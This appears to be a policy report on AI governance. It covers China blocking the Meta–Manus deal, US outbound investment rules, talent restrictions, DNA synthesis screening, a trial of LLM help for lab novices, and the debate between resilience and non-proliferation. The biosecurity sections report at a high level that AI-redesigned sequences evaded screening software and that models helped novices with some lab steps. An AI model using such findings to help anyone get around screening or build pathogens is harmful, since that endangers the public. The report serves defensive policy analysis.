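The order was a single sentence and gave no reasons. China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), issued it through the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Chinese law covers investment in China that foreigners make "directly or indirectly", so the office could treat an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one as foreign investment in a Chinese business.

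The order prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project", without naming a company. Chambers and the law firm O'Melveny take this wording as a sign that officials disregarded the Singapore registration and focused on the business that began in Beijing. The order does not specify how strong a connection to China must be for officials to block a deal, so founders who move abroad cannot easily tell when they are no longer subject to such controls.

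Companies must notify the office before a foreign investor gains "actual control" of a business in a sensitive field such as key technologies. Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Chinese firm JunHe, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that control can mean owning more than half the shares, having enough votes to influence major decisions, or being able to influence the company's staff, finances or technology. A full review can take 105 working days, or longer in special cases.

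A commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster quoted another lawyer, who said Meta and Manus should have notified the office but had not. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* reports that, according to the commentary, China used a security review instead of export law because a review can consider the technology, staff and data together, whereas export and data rules deal with each separately. Meta maintained that the deal complied fully with the law.

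Export law would also have been harder to use. The commerce ministry said in January that it would check the deal against rules on technology exports, data transfers and overseas investment, but it never announced a violation. The export catalogue's entry on speech and AI interfaces covers only technology designed for Chinese and minority languages, according to Chambers. It is unclear whether Manus's agent fell under that entry.

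Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that officials summoned co-founders Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to Beijing and told them they could travel only within China. The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance, not a formal exit ban, and the commerce ministry said in April that it was unaware of the matter.

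The travel restriction seems to have remained in place until at least August. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, the Financial Times reported that month that China planned to lift it, and that regulators had told Manus its business would not suffer once it had separated from Meta. Xiao was back in Singapore by 28 September. The timing suggests that officials used the restriction to make sure the founders helped reverse the sale.

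### A similar sale under the October draft

China's draft export controls would let officials act earlier. The registration requirement that began on 16 October covers foreign takeovers, and MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) applies it even to deals already under way. Registration does not block a sale, but the licence requirements and bans in the final catalogue could.

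ChinaTalk concludes that moving a company abroad before selling it would no longer help. A start-up following Manus's route might have to register when it transferred its technology to Singapore, months before a buyer appeared.

Much depends on whether the start-up's technology is on the list. Akin reports that the draft would ban exports of high-performance agents used in critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. An ordinary office assistant would not obviously fall under that ban. The treatment of minority investments is also unsettled, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Registration would also be hard to apply to engineers who emigrate and write new code from what they know.

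### What investors bring besides money

Besides money, an experienced investor brings management advice, introductions to customers and recruits, and a reputation that attracts other investors. President Biden's 2023 executive order on investment in China cited these "intangible benefits". The order was meant to stop Americans from helping Chinese companies develop sensitive technologies, even when no chip or software crossed a border.

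Ownership can transfer knowledge in the other direction, from a company to its owners. A minority investor may learn a company's plans through a board seat, as Benchmark could at Manus. A buyer with full control can read the code, copy the weights and assign the engineers to its own projects.

### American limits on outbound investment

Since 2 January 2025, US Treasury rules have banned some investments by Americans in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology, and have required investors to report others within 30 days of completion. For AI, any one of the features in the table is enough for the rules to apply.

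| Feature of the company's AI system | Treatment of the investment |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, mainly on biological sequence data | Banned |
| Intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but not in a banned category | Must be reported |
| Intended for cybersecurity or robot control, but not in a banned category | Must be reported |

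DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). An American could have bought shares in a company whose only model was V3 and reported the purchase afterwards. The largest Chinese training runs known by October 2026 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough for such a purchase to be banned.

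The rules cover even small shareholdings, but exempt most publicly traded shares and some passive investments in funds. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, Americans may not knowingly direct a foreign fund to make an investment that they could not legally make themselves. Without this rule, an American partner in a Singapore fund could easily avoid the ban.

The compute thresholds suit model developers better than companies like Manus, because a company that builds an agent on other developers' models may train very little itself, however capable its product is. Semafor reported in May 2025 that the Treasury was looking into Benchmark's investment in Manus.

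The programme was initially based on emergency powers. Congress gave it a separate legal basis in the COINS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to write new rules, and the existing ones apply until then, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The new rules will extend the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while Nicolás Maduro's government remains in power, Venezuela, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). They will also cover more technologies.

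Enforcement may not grow as quickly, because the Treasury may have too few staff to trace investments through funds in several countries. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the Treasury's pending budget request was for less than $10 million and seven new civilian staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

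### The effect on Chinese AI companies

American money was once important to Chinese AI. In a 2023 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Weinstein and Luong counted 401 investments with American participants between 2015 and 2021. These made up 17 per cent of all investments in Chinese AI companies and totalled $40.2 billion, or 37 per cent of the money raised. The dollar figure overstates the American contribution because it includes what other investors put into the same deals.

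Foreign investment in China had fallen sharply before the Treasury's rules took effect. Rhodium Group, a research firm, put American venture investment there at $1.3 billion in 2022, a ten-year low. New foreign direct investment of all kinds fell from about $344 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2023, according to China's official figures. A slowing economy, China's crackdown on its technology companies and fear of future American rules gave investors reasons to leave.

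Simply comparing 2024 with 2025 would therefore overstate the effect of the rules. A better test would compare Chinese AI companies with similar start-ups not covered by the rules, and American investors with European ones. But investors had known since August 2023 that limits were coming, so even this test would not count the deals they had already abandoned.

Chinese money can replace much of the capital. DeepSeek grew with funding from its founder's hedge fund, and Boyu Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, helped lead the October investment in Manus. The other lead investor, IDG, has long managed funds in US dollars, so a deal that looks Chinese may still include foreign money. Advice and contacts abroad are harder to replace, but they matter less to a company that sells mainly in China.

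### Knowledge that people carry

A paper can describe a training method without explaining what to do when a run fails. Engineers learn from experience which warning signs matter, which shortcuts are safe and which results are suspiciously good. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people find hard to write down and usually pass on by working together.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. Those that built a working laser had been in personal contact with people who already had one. Language models are easier to copy in some ways, since code runs the same anywhere, but Cottier's research on GPT-3 found that the engineering skill required was a significant obstacle.

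The United States tried to cut off this kind of help to Chinese chipmakers with its export controls of October 2022. American citizens, permanent residents and companies needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at Chinese factories, even if they supplied nothing made in America. The requirement covered logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and below, and advanced memory chips.

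Suppliers reacted within days. The Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese factories. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. A year later, the US government exempted individual Americans working for companies based in the United States or close partner countries, because their employers' exports were already subject to controls.

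The withdrawal did not stop China from making advanced chips. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, which already had foreign equipment and experienced engineers. The loss of expert help may still have reduced output or raised costs, but new limits on equipment took effect at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Some people chose China over their American status, including Gerald Yin, the head of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, who gave up his American citizenship.

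China also tries to keep expertise at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand their passports to its parent company. These limits may prevent recruitment and careless talk, but they also keep researchers from learning abroad.

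### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

A limit on foreign training could slow China only if its best researchers depended on such training. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston tested for this dependence in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, a 2025 study for Stanford's Hoover Institution. They used OpenAlex, a public database of research, to trace the institutions where the 223 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers had studied or worked.

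The database had career records for about 200 of DeepSeek's authors. More than half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at one in the United States. DeepSeek therefore built competitive models with a team trained mostly in China, and a ban on Chinese students at American universities would not have affected most of its authors.

The study cannot show how much the minority with American experience contributed, since one engineer may teach many colleagues. OpenAlex can also miss jobs at companies that publish little, and DeepSeek may have recruited more locally than its competitors. But the result fits the rapid growth of Chinese universities, so a shortage of domestic experts is probably not a weak point.

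### Ding's case for widespread skills

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a focus on star researchers misses most of what makes a country richer. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which become useful in almost every industry. The largest gains from them come decades after the invention, when ordinary firms reorganise their work around it. A country gains most if it has many engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs.

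Ding supports this with late nineteenth-century history. Germany led in much of the new science, especially chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy. Its advantage was the broad use of machine tools, which let factories in many industries make interchangeable parts. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and professional societies spread common methods among them.

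Wide adoption of AI can matter more than a technical lead. Suppose AI raises output by 10 per cent in firms that use it well, and these firms produce 30 per cent of a country's output. National output rises by 3 per cent. A better model that raises each firm's gain to 12 per cent would bring the national gain to 3.6 per cent. Training enough engineers to spread the original model to firms producing 60 per cent of output would bring it to 6 per cent.

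If Ding is right, keeping a few hundred experts from crossing a border will have little effect on China's long-term economic growth. It may change who trains the next leading model, but it won't determine whether a furniture factory in Sichuan can use one. Reversing the Manus sale also had little effect on this kind of diffusion.

The theory rests on a few historical cases, and AI may not follow them. Someone can use a chat assistant after a few minutes' practice, whereas factories took years to adapt to electric motors. If AI agents learn to do the work of the engineers who now install them, a shortage of engineers will matter less. But a firm will still need people who understand its work well enough to change it and to notice when the AI is wrong.

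The theory also does not apply to a small group seeking one dangerous capability. Terrorists who want to make a pathogen don't need thousands of engineers, and a single experienced biologist could turn a failed attempt into a successful one. A state trying to build one advanced weapon may also depend on a few specialists. Limits on individuals make more sense in these cases, if officials can identify the people and knowledge involved.

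### Costs to researchers and their countries

Broad limits on researchers can weaken the country that imposes them. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. The United States benefits from the expertise of these researchers, whom China trained. Driving them back to China would give China their expertise without it having to spy.

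Suspicion can push people out even if no rule requires them to leave. In a 2023 study, Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that about six in ten had thought of leaving the country. People with grievances may have been more likely to respond, and thinking of leaving is a much smaller step than leaving. But fear can also end collaborations, which a survey of departures would miss. Aghion and colleagues found that an American policy on joint research reduced citations to Chinese researchers' work.

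China faces a similar trade-off. An NDRC spokesman said after the Manus decision that the agency had "never required" Chinese technology companies to refuse foreign investment, Deng reported in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*. But founders who doubt they can sell to a foreign buyer have a reason to start their companies outside China, before they do any research there that the government could control. Investors may also pay less for a company with fewer possible buyers.

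Limits on people restrict freedom more directly than limits on chips or shares. The 2022 American rule could end an engineer's career in China, but it was public and people could apply for a licence. The security review order on Manus allowed no appeal to a court. Officials never publicly confirmed the limit on the founders' travel, so the two men had no published decision to challenge.

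## DNA synthesis screening and protection at the point of harm

Limits on people, money, chips and models are meant to stop a capability from spreading, but they cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A chatbot can only give advice, so someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs genetic material, equipment and laboratory skill. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply a dangerous sequence whichever model the customer used, so this control can keep working after a model has spread.

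### How a supplier checks an order

Researchers who need custom DNA or RNA send a supplier the sequence they want. Before making the molecule, the supplier uses software to compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use, then fill, delay or refuse the order. Guidance from ASPR, the US federal office for health emergencies, also recommends that everyone involved keep records when such material is transferred.

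Many large DNA suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, using a protocol from an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack draws on his experience as head of a DNA supplier to argue that voluntary screening is not enough. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning down a sale, so a supplier that skips it may win business from one that doesn't.

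The software also needs regular updates. Checking orders against a database works best when a dangerous sequence resembles a known one, and AI tools can design sequences that look less familiar. In October 2025, a study in *Science* reported that some AI-redesigned sequences had got past screening software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies distributed fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

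### Who has to screen

On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening compulsory for part of the American market. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory), from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation.

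To qualify, suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

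The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that also serve customers the policy covers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill early in 2027 and cover every supplier.

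Compulsory DNA synthesis screening has unusually broad support. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for it in June in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported it too, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. AI developers have an interest in a rule that falls mainly on DNA suppliers, but major American suppliers have also endorsed legislation covering the whole market.

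Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep American customers.

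### What screening still misses

It is unclear how much of the market has effective screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. By 2030 it wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those passed the tests, 72 per cent of suppliers would have working checks. The share of orders covered could differ, because a few large suppliers may handle much of the trade.

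About 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, so an American rule can bind many of them only if they want American customers. ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the agenda of the two countries' planned AI talks. Neither country would have to give up much, since the costs fall more on DNA suppliers than on AI developers.

The new policy does not apply to benchtop machines already in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also pointed out that screening synthetic DNA does not address other ways of altering organisms. In the same report, Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get enough money for the large amount of work it must do quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected a heavy burden on universities'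 biosafety officers but welcomed the policy because it would make misuse harder.

Monrad and colleagues report that Sentinel Bio has already had to change its strategy because of new laboratory techniques and AI agents, and that screening may become less robust than they had hoped. They are extending their work to other suppliers, such as contract laboratories, and to ways of alerting the police to signs of misuse.

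### A trial with 153 novices

Screening matters most if materials are hard to get and AI models make the other steps easier. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet.

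Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, although the virus they used was a type common in gene therapy. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the developers' safety filters were off, so the filters cannot explain the results.

| Result | Language models and internet | Internet only |
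|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models did not clearly increase completion of the three core tasks, which was the main measure. But only nine people completed them, so the estimate is very uncertain. The group with language models was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without models was 6.6 per cent, the rate with them could have been anywhere from about 1.6 to 17 per cent. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its rate to 7.8 per cent, above that of the group without them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes the same point about one or two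 lucky participants.

Results on smaller steps were more favourable to the models. The group with access to models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, partly because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

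The trial suggests that lack of skill was a barrier for beginners. About 94 per cent of participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory with the necessary materials in stock. The trial did not measure how hard it would be to obtain materials outside such a laboratory, which is the barrier that screening strengthens. It also shows little about how much models can help trained biologists.

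The models had done much better on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's senior researchers for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. A model's high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a novice can do the work with its help.

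### Why later models may help more

Bad advice was part of the problem in 2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models were often wrong in their conversations with participants, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If inaccurate answers held back the 2025 participants, a new trial might show a larger effect.

Some of the barrier would remain. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work. But *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on lab inexperience for security. People can gain experience, and one trained person may be able to help others. The case for protecting materials therefore doesn't depend on proof that current models can guide a novice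 through the whole process.

### Adaptation buffers

Screening is one way to prepare society for a capability while only a few developers have it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. It begins when the leading models show what attackers will soon be able to do and ends when comparable models are widely available.

Toner's argument depends on what a policy is trying to control. If a government wants to limit how many developers can build the most advanced models, it can concentrate on a few very large computing clusters. But if it wants to prevent people from getting help with a particular attack, it has to control a fixed level of capability, which becomes cheaper to reach every year. It then has to supervise more and more people and machines, and its controls become more intrusive and less effective.

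She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI has developed this way, although nuclear technology has not.

Toner suggests using the buffer to train the operators of power grids and other critical systems, build new defensive software, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

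Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous capability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. Toner supports limited delays but opposes permanent attempts to keep a capability from spreading. She leaves out the danger that AI systems escape human control, because society has much less experience with that problem than with criminals who get new tools.

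### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps from AI capability to harm, which helps identify defences that might otherwise be overlooked. A developer builds a capability, it spreads, and someone uses it harmfully, causing an initial harm and then wider damage. Limits on models act on the early steps, while adaptation takes the spread as given and acts on the later ones.

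The main example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails, gets into an arms manufacturer's computers and sells secrets to a foreign government. This example appears in the table beside an attack with a pathogen.

| Type of measure | Email attack | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Make staff names and contact details harder to obtain | Screen DNA orders and punish misuse |
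| Defend against the initial harm | Train staff to spot false emails and restrict access to sensitive files | Vaccinate people and distribute protective equipment |
| Remedy the effects | Plant false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful | Detect the outbreak early, treat patients and expand hospital capacity |

Several of these measures would help even if no one used AI. Anti-phishing training also protects against phishing emails written by people, and a hospital ready for a man-made epidemic is also ready for a natural one. This is why Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation.

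Adaptation can also preserve useful access to AI. Filters that remove virology from a model may hinder a terrorist, but they may also hinder a student or a scientist trying to cure a disease. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a society with better defences can accept the risk of leaving more of these uses open.

These measures need money long before anyone knows whether an attack will happen. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has committed £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £200 million more from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and will study how to stop models from helping people make biological weapons.

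### Resilience or non-proliferation

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, favour stricter limits on access. In a 2025 paper, they proposed tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of models that terrorists could misuse, and building safeguards into AI systems. As Toner reconstructs the wider argument for such policies, AI may soon make very destructive attacks easier, some people will attempt them, existing defences cannot reliably stop them, and a single successful attack could kill thousands or millions. The argument concludes that the only adequate response is to keep models that could aid such attacks away from dangerous people.

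Toner accepts everything except the conclusion. She thinks an indefinite ban on access would fail and would require too much surveillance.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it responds to predicted harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the ordinary legislative process. A ban on releasing a model could do all three. They ask supporters of such measures where they would stop, because keeping a capability from spreading may require a government to license new models, forbid open weights and eventually restrict researchers' movements.

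They would rather improve resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. Their best evidence comes from software. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used the same tools, often with better access to the systems they were testing, so the tools became an important part of security work. The authors admit that attackers had the advantage for a period in the early internet, when teenagers could disable major websites.

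That history is less reassuring about biology, which has no equivalent of a quick software patch. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at those points, for example by screening DNA synthesis orders, without controlling AI models.

Screening resembles non-proliferation in that it keeps a physical material away from dangerous customers. Kapoor and Narayanan think that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent. Synthetic DNA gives biology a weaker bottleneck. It is easier to police than downloaded weights but much harder than enriched uranium, because many companies make it for ordinary research.

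Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that resilience requires many agencies, companies and local institutions to work together, which the US government is bad at organising. Restrictions on AI companies look attractive partly because the president can impose them alone. The difficulty of organising resilience is a serious weakness in their position. If governments will not pay for defences, resilience may be a good policy that does not happen, and a temporary limit on models may be the only protection available.

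The two positions are closer in practice than their labels suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan consider pre-release testing a relatively mild measure and accept that limiting access can help in the short term. Toner supports delays that give defenders time to act. The case for delay is strongest when defences against a capability take years to build, which is most likely in biology. RAND, cited by Hindustan Times, recommends combining access limits with screening, misuse detection, deterrence and response because no single safeguard is enough.

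### Whether defences can arrive in time

A buffer helps only if it lasts at least as long as the defence takes to build. The lag of four to seven months was measured in mid-2026 on general benchmarks and cyber tests, so the lag for biological skills could differ. The table shows how long some defences have taken.

| Defence | Period | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for a serious flaw in open-source software | From finding or reporting the flaw to releasing a patch, for flaws fixed in Anthropic's project | 2 weeks on average |
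| American policy on DNA screening | From the original deadline in August 2025 to full effect in October 2027 | About 26 months |
| American law covering all DNA suppliers | From the Senate bill in January 2026 to binding rules, if Congress acts in early 2027 and the rules take a year | About 2 years |
| EU duties on standalone high-risk AI systems | From the AI Act's entry into force to the date the duties apply | 40 months |

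Software makers can finish a patch well within the lag, but only if somebody has time to write it. The patch does not protect a hospital until the hospital installs it.

Laws usually take a long time to put in place. Scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and private groups developed voluntary screening software in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). About two decades later, the American rules still cover only federally funded buyers. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after it was signed, but testing screening software and certifying suppliers takes longer than that.

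Toner acknowledges that a buffer may be too short, or that several threats may arrive at once. A new technique could make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, with almost no warning. Some attacks may remain easier to carry out than to defend against. ChinaTalk notes that biosecurity can work 99.9 per cent of the time and still fail catastrophically if one capable attacker finds a gap.

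A slow defence therefore has to begin before the capability appears. With a lag of four to seven months, if officials started work on a 26-month policy only when the first capable model was released, the policy would arrive 19 to 22 months too late. They would have to start that much earlier, based on a forecast, or delay the model's spread by the same amount.
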